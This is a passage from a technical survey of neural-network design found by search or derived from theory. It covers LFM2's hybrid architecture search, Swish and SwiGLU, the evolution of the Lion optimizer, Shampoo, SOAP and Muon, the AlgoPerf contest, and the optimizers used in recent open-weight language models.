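Liquid AI, which builds models for phones and laptops, searched before pretraining instead. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a search space that included full attention, attention over a limited window, many kinds of linear attention and related layers, and short convolutions. The search also set the order of the layers and the width of the feed-forward part. Liquid AI ran every candidate on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and a laptop processor and rejected those that were too slow or used too much memory. It trained candidates on a reference dataset and scored them on more than 50 quality tests.

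The search repeatedly produced a simple hybrid in which most layers are gated convolutions over three tokens and a few are full attention. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, six of them with attention. Adding linear attention did not improve quality within the same limits and usually made the model slower.

On a Galaxy S25, the Liquid AI model generates 70 tokens per second after a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 55 for Llama-3.2-1B and 40 for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. But after a 4,000-token prompt, Google's slightly smaller Gemma-3-1B is faster, generating 67 tokens per second compared with the Liquid AI model's 56.

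STAR, an earlier search by the same company, had used perplexity as a proxy for quality and cache size as a proxy for speed. Liquid AI found that neither reliably predicted test scores or speed on real devices. Measuring the real targets mattered much more than the choice of search space or search method. Zhao and colleagues also found that perplexity can be misleading. When they replaced part of the attention formula with a sigmoid function, loss rose by only 2.4%, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. A search that selects candidates by loss could easily keep such a design.

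### New layers and new arrangements

Primer's search could invent an operation, while the later searches mostly decide how many of each known part to use and where.

| Search | Starting point | What the search chose | Reported gain | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primer | Program for a Transformer block | Basic operations inside the block | 4.2 times less training compute than T5, or 2 times less than an improved T5 | Same perplexity |
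| Puzzle | Trained Llama-3.1-70B | Size or removal of each layer's two parts | 2.17 times the throughput | 98.4% of the original's accuracy |
| Jet-Nemotron | Trained Qwen2.5-1.5B | Positions of full attention, type of linear attention, head sizes | 12 times the throughput at 64,000 tokens | MMLU 60.8%, up from 59.5% |
| LFM2 | List of existing layer types | Type, number and order of layers | Up to twice as fast as similar models on CPUs | Similar or better |

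Arranging known parts is a much easier search problem because the options all work to some degree, unlike random TensorFlow programs, and a program can measure their speed directly. The best arrangement also depends on the chip and the length of the text, which is a reason to search again for each use. But people write the list of parts, and that list limits how good the result can be. Chen, Wu and colleagues ran an earlier search of this kind for an image Transformer in *Searching the Search Space of Vision Transformer*. Their program chose the number of blocks, the widths and the attention windows. The resulting network reached 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for Swin-T, a hand-designed network of the same size.

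*DASH* (2026) reduced the search for a hybrid arrangement to minutes on one GPU. Its models, made from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, retrieved information from long texts better than the released Jet-Nemotron models. *JetViT* (2026) applied a similar search to image Transformers, with some loss of quality. On a test of labelling image regions, full attention scored 68.7, the mixture of two less compute-intensive layer types found by the search scored 66.4, and the better of those two types alone scored 65.1. Liquid AI has extended the LFM2 family to 24 billion weights and released a new 350-million-weight model in April 2026, according to LabIndex's *LFM2 (Liquid Foundation Models 2)*. It is unclear whether the company ran a new search for either model.

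Giving a search more components to choose from can make it less reliable. *STrans* (Jia, 2026) used DARTS to build Transformers that forecast time series such as electricity use, weather and exchange rates. For each layer, the search chose among five kinds of attention, three normalizations, five activation functions and five versions of the skip connection. Jia found that complex searched architectures often failed badly while simpler ones generalized better, and called this "search overfitting". The main results cover only the architectures Jia finally selected, so they do not show how often the others failed or by how much.

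Even the selected architectures had small and uneven leads. Jia reports improvements of 3.0% on solar power, 5.6% on exchange rates and 8.5% on weather over iTransformer, a hand-designed model, but the largest reductions in squared error in the main table are 2.5%, 4.8% and 6.9% on those datasets. On one of the electricity datasets, the hand-designed PatchTST had a lower error than the selected architecture at all four forecast lengths. On another, RLinear, a simple linear model, did better at three of the four. The search did take little compute, at 0.11 GPU-days for the exchange-rate data, including validation.

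## Swish and Lion: formulas found by program search

Squared ReLU, the part of Primer that other developers have adopted, is a one-line formula. Some searches look directly for such formulas and leave the rest of the network unchanged. They produce results that people can read, check and type into their own code. The two best known are Swish, an activation function from 2017, and Lion, an optimizer from 2023. Many leading open language models now use Swish in their feed-forward layers. Lion trains language models about as well as AdamW in most independent tests, but it has not replaced AdamW.

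### The search for Swish

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built candidate activation functions from a small unit, $b(u_1(x_1), u_2(x_2))$, in which two unary functions each transform an input and a binary function combines the results. They chose from 25 unary functions, such as sine and square root, and ten binary ones. One unit allows 6,250 combinations, few enough to test them all. Chains of several units allow about $10^{12}$, so they searched those with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. For each candidate they tested, they trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and recorded its validation accuracy.

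Complicated functions consistently did worse than simple ones. The team tried eight of the best new functions in three larger networks, and only two matched or beat ReLU in all three. They chose one of these and named it Swish:

$$f(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\beta$ is either a constant or a number that training adjusts. As $\beta$ grows very large, Swish approaches ReLU. With $\beta = 1$, Swish is a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points in a phone-sized NASNet-A and by 0.6 points in a larger hand-designed network.

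Two earlier papers had already described the same function. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) calls $x\sigma(x)$ the SiLU and reports that it performs worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed it in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), eight months before the Swish paper, for networks that play Tetris and Atari games. They derived it from the energy formula of an older kind of network and argued that its minimum of about −0.28 acts as a soft floor that discourages large weights. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with $\beta = 1$ is the function Elfwing and colleagues proposed.

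Most of Swish was also built into the search space. The list of binary functions included $\sigma(x_1) \cdot x_2$, so a single unit with $\beta x$ and $x$ as its inputs gives Swish. The search was still useful because it picked this function out of thousands and led the team to test it widely.

### How much Swish adds to SwiGLU

Language models use Swish inside a gated layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several such layers, including SwiGLU:

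$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\big(\text{Swish}(Vx) \odot Ux\big)$$

The gate, $Vx$ after its activation function, scales each entry of $Ux$. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made it a third narrower to keep the number of weights the same. The table gives the trained models' log-perplexity (lower is better) on held-out text.

| Activation function | Plain layer | Gated layer |
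|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | – | 1.648 |

Without a gate, Swish was slightly worse than ReLU. Adding a gate to the ReLU layer lowered log-perplexity by 0.032, and replacing ReLU with Swish inside the gate lowered it by only another 0.009. Repeated SwiGLU runs of shorter length had a standard deviation of 0.010, so the gain from Swish could be noise. Even a gate with no activation function beat every layer without a gate. Most of SwiGLU's advantage therefore comes from its human-designed gate.

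Besides the Llama and Qwen families, DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 also use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Google's Gemma models use the GELU gate instead, as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes. Swish has reached leading models, which no searched cell has done. But it is weak evidence that search finds what people miss, because people had found the function first and the hand-designed GELU works just as well in the same place.

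### Early searches for optimizers

The search space for Swish followed an earlier one for optimizers. In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) had a controller write update rules from ingredients such as the gradient $g$, its running average $m$, and even Adam's complete update. Each rule trained a two-layer image network for five epochs, and a search took less than a day on 100 CPUs. Two of the rules it found were

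$$\text{PowerSign: } e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\,g \qquad\qquad \text{AddSign: } \big(1+\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)\big)\,g$$

PowerSign and AddSign both take larger steps when the latest gradient has the same sign as the running average of gradients. PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.72 if the signs match and by 0.37 if they differ, while AddSign multiplies it by 2 or 0. The discovered rules raised the ImageNet accuracy of a network small enough to run on a phone by up to 0.4 percentage points, but they did not carry over to Transformers. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested them on a small image Transformer, where both reached 77.4% accuracy and AdamW reached 78.9%.

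In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve the entire learning algorithm. Each program has three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the error. The 65 available operations are typically learned by the end of high school. Starting from empty programs, evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. However, the team allowed only operations that such a network needs in this experiment.

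With the full list, the best evolved program told pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. Modern image networks are far more accurate, and the search space could not express convolution. Good programs were also so rare that random search, which had worked so well on cells, was of little use. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million was acceptable.

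### How evolution found Lion

Chen and colleagues, several of them from the AutoML-Zero team, narrowed the problem to the optimizer and started from AdamW. Each candidate is a short program that takes the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, and returns the change to the weights. Mutations insert a statement, delete one, or alter an argument. The search uses AmoebaNet's evolutionary procedure, but with a population of 1,000 programs and only two drawn in each cycle.

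Before running a program, the system checked it for errors and for whether it computed the same thing as an earlier one. About 90% of programs were duplicates, so each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, which cut the compute needed roughly tenfold. The proxy tasks were tiny, such as training a three-layer image Transformer on a tenth of ImageNet, and took at most 20 minutes on one TPU chip. The whole search used about 3,000 TPU-days. Evolution clearly beat both random search and tuning AdamW's constants, even when each had four times as much compute.

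The target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies, and many programs did not work well at the larger scale. Partway through a search, scores on a task 500 times larger than the proxy began to fall while scores on the proxy kept rising. This happened early in half of 50 searches, and the searches in which it happened late produced better optimizers. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best programs on progressively larger tasks. Only programs that beat the baseline on a task ten times the size of the proxy advanced to one 100 times the size.

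The winning program had 21 statements. Software removed nine that had no effect, and people reduced the remaining twelve to six. They deleted a clipping step and an arcsine after checking that quality did not fall. They also noticed that the program divided a number by the square root of its square, which leaves only its sign.

The other simplification merged two averaging steps into one. If $v$ is the stored average, the program computes $c = 0.9v + 0.1g$ and then stores $1.109c - 0.109g$, which works out to about $0.998v + 0.002g$. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99, and made 0.99 the default weight on $v$. The published optimizer averages over roughly the last 100 gradients, while the evolved program averaged over more than 500.

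### Lion beside AdamW

Both optimizers change the weights by

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,(u_t + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1})$$

and differ in how they compute the direction $u_t$.

| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Direction $u_t$ | $\hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)$ | $\text{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t\big)$ |
| First stored average | $m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$ | $m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t$ |
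| Second stored average | $v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$ | None |
| Default $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | 0.9, 0.999 | 0.9, 0.99 |

Take two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Their stored averages are 0.02 and −0.001, and their new gradients are −0.1 and 0.03. Lion first mixes each average with the new gradient:

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times (-0.1) = 0.008 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times (-0.001) + 0.1 \times 0.03 = 0.0021$$

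Both results are positive, so both signs are +1. The weights become

$$0.5 - 0.001\,(1 + 0.05) = 0.49895 \qquad\qquad -0.2 - 0.001\,(1 - 0.02) = -0.20098$$

and the stored averages become 0.0188 and −0.00069. For the first weight the average outweighed the new gradient, and for the second the new gradient outweighed the average. Both weights moved by about 0.001 even though one mixture was nearly four times as large as the other. The second average is still negative after the step because Lion gives a new gradient a weight of 10% when it chooses a direction but only 1% when it updates its memory.

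AdamW takes smaller steps for a weight whose gradients keep changing sign, while Lion always takes a full-sized step. Lion therefore needs a learning rate about three to ten times lower, with the weight decay raised to match. It also stores one number per weight, where AdamW stores two. At full precision, this saves about 4 GB for every billion weights, according to *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026).

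### Reported gains and independent tests

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of a medium-sized Transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%. With strong data augmentation, the gain was smaller, from 80.1% to 80.8%. On a much larger image collection, Lion reached the same accuracy with up to five times less compute, and it trained an image generator in 2.3 times fewer steps.

The gains on text were smaller. On two modest datasets, Lion needed as little as half the compute of AdamW. But for language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens, its perplexity was no better than that of Adafactor, a hand-designed relative of Adam. The largest model scored slightly higher on language understanding with Lion than with Adafactor, 61.7 against 61.3.

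Other groups have mostly found that Lion has no advantage on text. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, tuned five optimizers on models with 150 million to 1.2 billion weights. Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Signum did about equally well. Signum is a hand-designed rule equivalent to Lion with $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, so Lion's use of two separate constants made little difference. It had mattered more in Chen and colleagues' image tests, where it added about 0.9 to 1.3 points over versions with a single constant. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) reports that the best of many Lion runs did not beat a carefully tuned AdamW at 110 million weights.

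Batch size explains part of the disagreement. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, and taking the sign turns a tiny, uncertain value into a full step. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared eleven methods by training 2,900 models. Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens and much better with 131,000, where it beat AdamW in short runs. Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern on images, where the best batch size was 256 for AdamW and 4,096 for Lion. Big training runs normally use larger batches, which should favour Lion. However, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that the gains of alternative optimizers over a well-tuned AdamW shrink as models grow.

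Lion can also be hard to tune. In *PowerStep* (2026), it came close to AdamW on an 8-billion-weight model at the recommended lower learning rate but became unstable at AdamW's usual one. *Adam-mini* (2024) reports that Lion could not be made to work even with published tuning advice. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), it diverged in two of three runs on one text dataset.

Google has used Lion in production to train the model that predicts clicks on search ads. Ranganath describes AdamW as still dominant for language models in 2026, and no developer of a leading model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported using Lion. This is probably because developers who already have good settings for AdamW gain too little from switching to justify tuning again. Inconvenience is an unlikely reason, since Lion's update rule takes six lines of code and saves memory.

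### What readability makes possible

Because Lion is a formula, people could remove its useless parts, recognize Signum as a special case, predict trouble with small batches, and modify it. One variant, described in *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), replaces the abrupt sign function with a smooth arctangent to avoid convergence problems. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cautious Optimizers*, made the same one-line change to Lion and AdamW and proved that it preserves their convergence guarantees. *OLion* (2026) combines the sign step with the orthogonalization used in Muon, and this combination did best in the paper's own fine-tuning tests on an 8-billion-weight model.

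A learned optimizer is much harder to repair in this way, because its behaviour is spread over thousands of parameters. Evolved code can also be obscure, but people can work through it. In AutoML-Zero, some programs set an important constant through an unrelated calculation that happened to give a good value on the search tasks but would fail on others. Real and colleagues found such lines by hand and replaced them with tunable constants.

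*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left the search for readable programs out of its experiments because a single run may need 30,000 evaluations, and programs with different structures are hard to run in parallel on one GPU. Later projects have used language models instead of random mutations to propose candidate programs.

A short formula can still be hard to explain. Shazeer offered no reason for the success of SwiGLU and its relatives, and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Developers adopted SwiGLU anyway, because they could add it to their own models in a few lines of code and measure the result.

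## Shampoo, SOAP and Muon: optimizers derived from theory

Muon, unlike Lion, has begun to replace AdamW. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three of the leading developers of open-weight models, now train most of their models' weights with it. People derived Muon from mathematical arguments about matrices and then adjusted it by trial and error. Muon and the closely related SOAP both grew out of Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018. All three treat a layer's weights as a matrix, whereas AdamW and Lion treat them as separate numbers.

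### Shampoo and SOAP

A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs multiplies its input by an $m \times n$ weight matrix, so the gradient $G$ of those weights is also an $m \times n$ matrix. AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size and ignores the other entries, even though entries are often correlated. For example, if two inputs usually rise and fall together, so do the gradients of their weights. Correcting for all these correlations would take a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which would have about 280 trillion entries for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix.

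Shampoo keeps two much smaller tables, one for correlations between rows and one for correlations between columns. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from Nvidia, write them as

$$L_t = \beta L_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_t G_t^{\top}, \qquad R_t = \beta R_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_t^{\top} G_t$$

and Shampoo's update direction as

$$L_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R_t^{-1/4}$$

The exponent of −1/4 has the same purpose as the square root in AdamW. AdamW multiplies the gradient by the average squared gradient to the power −1/2. Shampoo corrects on two sides, so each side uses half that exponent. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, $L$ and $R$ become 100 times larger. Each side then shrinks the update by an additional factor of $100^{1/4} \approx 3.16$, and together they cancel the factor of ten.

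SOAP combines this idea with Adam. The matrices $L$ and $R$ each have a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which they only stretch. Put these eigenvectors into the columns of $Q_L$ and $Q_R$. SOAP rotates the averaged gradient $M$ into these directions, applies Adam's division there, and rotates the result back:

$$Q_L\;\text{Adam}\big(Q_L^{\top} M\, Q_R\big)\;Q_R^{\top}$$

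After the rotation, the rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, so treating each entry separately loses less information. If the eigenvectors already line up with the rows and columns, SOAP is identical to AdamW. For a square weight matrix, SOAP keeps six matrices of the same size in memory, while AdamW keeps two and Muon keeps one.

The theory does not specify how often to update the eigenvectors. Updating them takes a lot of computation, so SOAP's reference code did it only about every ten steps and left out the latest gradient. Khona and colleagues found that this caused oscillations when they trained a model with 621 million weights using large batches. That model recovered, but one with 8 billion weights diverged. To fix the problem, they had to update the eigenvectors at every step and include the current gradient. A different way of accumulating $L$ and $R$, taken from a Shampoo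 variant, reduced the remaining spikes in the loss.

### How Muon simplifies Shampoo

Muon does without $L$ and $R$. To see why this is possible, take Shampoo without any averaging, so that $L = GG^{\top}$ and $R = G^{\top}G$. Any matrix can be written as $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the factors by which $G$ stretches its input along those directions. Then $L^{-1/4} = U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^{\top}$ and $R^{-1/4} = V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^{\top}$, and the update becomes

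$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4} = U\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,V^{\top} = UV^{\top}$$

The result has the same directions as $G$, but all its singular values are one. This operation is called orthogonalization. Muon applies it to the momentum matrix $M$, a running average of the gradients.

A second argument, the steepest-descent view, leads to the same formula. A small step $-\eta\,O$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\,\langle G, O\rangle$, where $\langle G, O\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. A bigger $O$ always appears to help, so the question only makes sense with a limit on the size of $O$, and the best step depends on how one measures size. If no entry may exceed one, the best choice is the sign of each gradient, which is AdamW's update without averaging. If instead $O$ may not stretch any input by more than a factor of one, then

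$$\langle G, O\rangle = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i^{\top} O\, v_i \;\le\; \sum_i \sigma_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $G$, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the columns of $U$ and $V$. The choice $O = UV^{\top}$ reaches this limit. The argument for limiting the stretch is that a layer's weights exist to multiply inputs, so the limit controls how far one step can change the layer's output.

### Newton–Schulz and a worked example

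Finding $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step is slow on graphics chips, so Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$ using only matrix multiplications. It first divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which ensures that no singular value exceeds one. It then repeats the Newton–Schulz step

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^{\top})X + c\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

Each step leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and turns every singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. The usual coefficients are $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, so each step multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.4. According to a comment in Muon's code, the coefficients were chosen, partly empirically, to maximize the slope at zero.

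Take the momentum matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5.1 & 4.9 \\ 4.9 & 5.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix turns the input $(1, 1)$ into $(10, 10)$ and the input $(1, -1)$ into $(0.2, -0.2)$, so its singular values are 10 and 0.2. The table shows how they change over five Newton–Schulz steps.

| Step | Large singular value | Small singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Start, after division | 1.000 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.069 |
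| 2 | 1.113 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 1.090 | 1.050 |
| 5 | 0.697 | 0.682 |

The ratio between them falls from 50 to 1.02. Neither value settles at one, because these coefficients turn a singular value of 1 into 0.701, but the two end up almost equal. Apart from overall scale, Muon's update is therefore close to the exact $UV^{\top}$, shown here beside AdamW's update for the same matrix:

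$$\text{Muon: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The AdamW matrix is for steady gradients, where dividing each entry by its typical size gives about one. It maps the strong direction, $(1, 1)$, to $(2, 2)$ and the weak direction, $(1, -1)$, to $(0, 0)$, so AdamW's step changes only how the layer responds to the strong direction. Muon moves equally far along both, which helps if the weak direction carries a real signal and hurts if it is mostly noise.

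Muon's advantage here is tiny by the steepest-descent measure. If both updates are scaled to the same maximum stretch, $\langle M, O\rangle$ is 10.2 for Muon and 10.0 for AdamW. If orthogonalization helps, it is more likely because weak directions add up over thousands of steps than because each step lowers the loss much faster. Even that explanation is in doubt, since *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) argues that updates with random or inverted singular values work just as well.

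Developers have since changed the iteration to bring the singular values closer to 1. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses eight steps with the coefficients above and then two with $a = 2$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = 0.5$, which leave a singular value of 1 unchanged. In the example, this brings both singular values to 1.00. Khona and colleagues use 16 steps with other coefficients, and found that exact orthogonalization gave a slightly lower loss still.

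### AlgoPerf

It was hard to tell from the papers that introduced these methods whether they save time in practice. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) attributed slow progress to the lack of a convincing way to compare optimizers, and introduced a contest called AlgoPerf. Entrants may change the update rule, the schedule and the order of the data, but not the network. The score depends on how long each entry takes to reach a target accuracy on a standard machine with eight Nvidia V100 chips.

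The first competition, in 2024, drew 18 entries from ten teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules and results. The eight tasks included predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, recognizing speech and translating text. Most tasks had altered versions, for example with a different activation function. An entry that failed on the altered version lost its score on the original, which made it risky to tailor an optimizer to the benchmark.

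The competition had two sets of rules. With external tuning, entrants specified one range of settings for all tasks. The organizers drew five combinations from that range and counted the fastest run, then repeated this five times and took the median. With self-tuning, an entry had to work without any task-specific settings or find them within its own running time. Scoring all the entries took about 49,000 hours on the eight-chip machines.

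Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning contest and a $25,000 prize from the organizer, MLCommons. On average it trained 28% faster than the baseline, NAdamW, which is AdamW with Nesterov's look-ahead momentum. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks and won mainly because it was reliable on most of them. On translation, the only text-generation task, Shampoo used 80% of the time limit, the baseline 86% and Schedule-Free AdamW 33%. The result shows that a matrix method can save training time across many kinds of network, but it is weak evidence about language models.

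Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning contest. It was the only entry to beat the baseline, training 8% faster. No entry in either contest reached the target on every task.

### How the advantage changes with model size

Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford designed a stricter test for language models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights, using one to eight times the training text suggested by the Chinchilla ratio, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per weight.

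They tuned every optimizer separately, in three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one setting at a time and kept a change only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped.
2. They identified the settings whose best values depended on model size or data, and tuned only those for six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-weight model. As a check, they tuned AdamW fully at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

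Careful tuning removed much of the advantage that earlier papers reported. Many of those papers used a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe for their AdamW baseline, and changing it alone made AdamW train up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million weights. Copying settings from one optimizer to another also makes a comparison unfair, since the best weight decay, for example, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion.

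Wen and colleagues measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the other optimizer used. Methods that scale each weight separately, such as Lion, performed much like AdamW after tuning, and Lion fell further behind as models grew. The matrix methods, including Muon and SOAP, were all about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models, with a maximum of 1.4. At 1.2 billion weights, the speed-up fell to about 1.1, and NAdamW did roughly as well. On ten language tasks, the largest AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the Muon model 67.0%. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights and the basic Chinchilla ratio.

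The speed-up of the matrix methods also grew with the number of tokens per weight, and SOAP overtook Muon in the longest runs. Batch size may explain why Semenov and colleagues found, in a similar comparison, that two modified versions of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues point out that the most thoroughly tuned tests in that study used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000.

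Leading models train with far larger batches, because a large batch lets more chips work at once. Khona and colleagues tested large batches of 25 to 100 million tokens. As the batch grew, AdamW became unstable and used tokens less efficiently, while Muon and SOAP kept working. They suggest this happens because large batches contain little noise, which leaves AdamW's estimates of typical gradient size poorly calibrated, but they did not test this explanation. They also set the learning rate for larger batches by a rule instead of a new sweep, so poor tuning could account for some of AdamW's poor performance.

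The differences between Muon and AdamW were small at equal batch sizes. Khona and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 3 trillion tokens. Replacing AdamW with Muon raised the MMLU score from 73.4% to 73.7% and a maths average from 79.7% to 82.5%, and left coding unchanged at 62.2%. In a model with 72 billion weights, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even with twice the batch size. Its coding average was higher (63.5% against 59.0%), but its maths average was lower (80.8% against 84.0%).

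These runs do not support a simple forecast that Muon's advantage disappears above a few billion weights, but they do not directly contradict Wen and colleagues either. The 30-billion-weight model was trained on about 100 tokens per weight, five times the ratio in the 7-billion-weight forecast. For developers of large models, Muon's main attractions are probably larger usable batches and lower memory use, more than a large saving in tokens.

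### From a speed contest to Kimi K2

Muon, devised by Keller Jordan, began in a hobbyist contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that AdamW needed over 30% more data than Muon for the same result, while Muon added less than 3% to the running time. Muon improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35 and cut the record for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip.

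Moonshot AI published a paper in 2025 on using Muon for larger models. It added weight decay and a rule for matching the size of Muon's steps to AdamW's. An orthogonalized $m \times n$ matrix has typical entries of size $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, so the same learning rate would move a large matrix too little. Moonshot's version, with $O_t$ as the orthogonalized momentum, is

$$W_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,W_{t-1} - \eta_t \cdot 0.2\,\sqrt{\max(m,n)}\;O_t$$

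The factor of 0.2 reflects the typical size of AdamW's updates. When gradients are mostly noise, they partly cancel in the running average, leaving about $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$ of their typical size, which is 0.23 for $\beta_1 = 0.9$. This correction made switching to Muon much easier. According to the documentation of PyTorch, which now includes Muon, developers can keep the learning rate and weight decay they had already tuned for AdamW.

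*Kimi K2* (2025) describes the first use of Muon in a model with a trillion weights. At that size, Muon ran into a new problem because the attention scores between queries and keys could grow without limit. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip. If the largest score in an attention head, $S_{\max}$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S_{\max}}$, which brings the score back to $\tau$. Moonshot then trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no spikes in the loss. Z.ai's GLM-4.5, released soon afterwards, also used Muon.

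Theory suggested Muon's central operation, but people found most of the surrounding recipe by experiment. The steepest-descent argument did not predict the need for QK-Clip or settle which weights Muon should train. Developers normally leave the normalization weights to AdamW, and Khona and colleagues found that the small convolution filters in their models also trained better with it. They dropped Nesterov momentum because it did not help, while DeepSeek kept it.

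### Optimizers in the leading open-weight models

In 2025, Wen and colleagues named Kimi K2 as the one notable exception to the use of AdamW in large-scale training. Several leading developers have since switched away from AdamW. The table covers models whose optimizers are public, and a dash marks missing information.

| Model | Most weight matrices | Other weights | Learning-rate schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
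| Kimi K2 (2025) | Muon with QK-Clip | – | – |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Muon | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | AdamW | AdamW | Warmup-stable-decay |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Muon | AdamW | Long constant phase, then cosine decay |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Muon, separately for each attention head | – | Cosine |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Muon, separately for each head's queries and keys | Row-and-column scaling for embeddings and output layer, AdamW for the rest | Decay in a final stage |

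DeepSeek chose Muon for its faster convergence and better stability, and used it to train a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The model's attention layers rescale queries and keys before comparing them, so DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two further changes. The query weights of all attention heads normally form one large matrix, and orthogonalizing it as a whole ignores differences between heads. DeepSeek found that splitting the matrix by head and orthogonalizing each part separately works better, and the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 teams found the same. The model also has 196 billion weights in lookup tables, for which Adam would have needed too much memory. DeepSeek replaced Adam there, and in the embeddings and output layer, with a rule that alternately rescales the rows and columns of the momentum matrix until all have about the same typical size. This rule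 stores one number per weight instead of two and did better than Adam in DeepSeek's tests.

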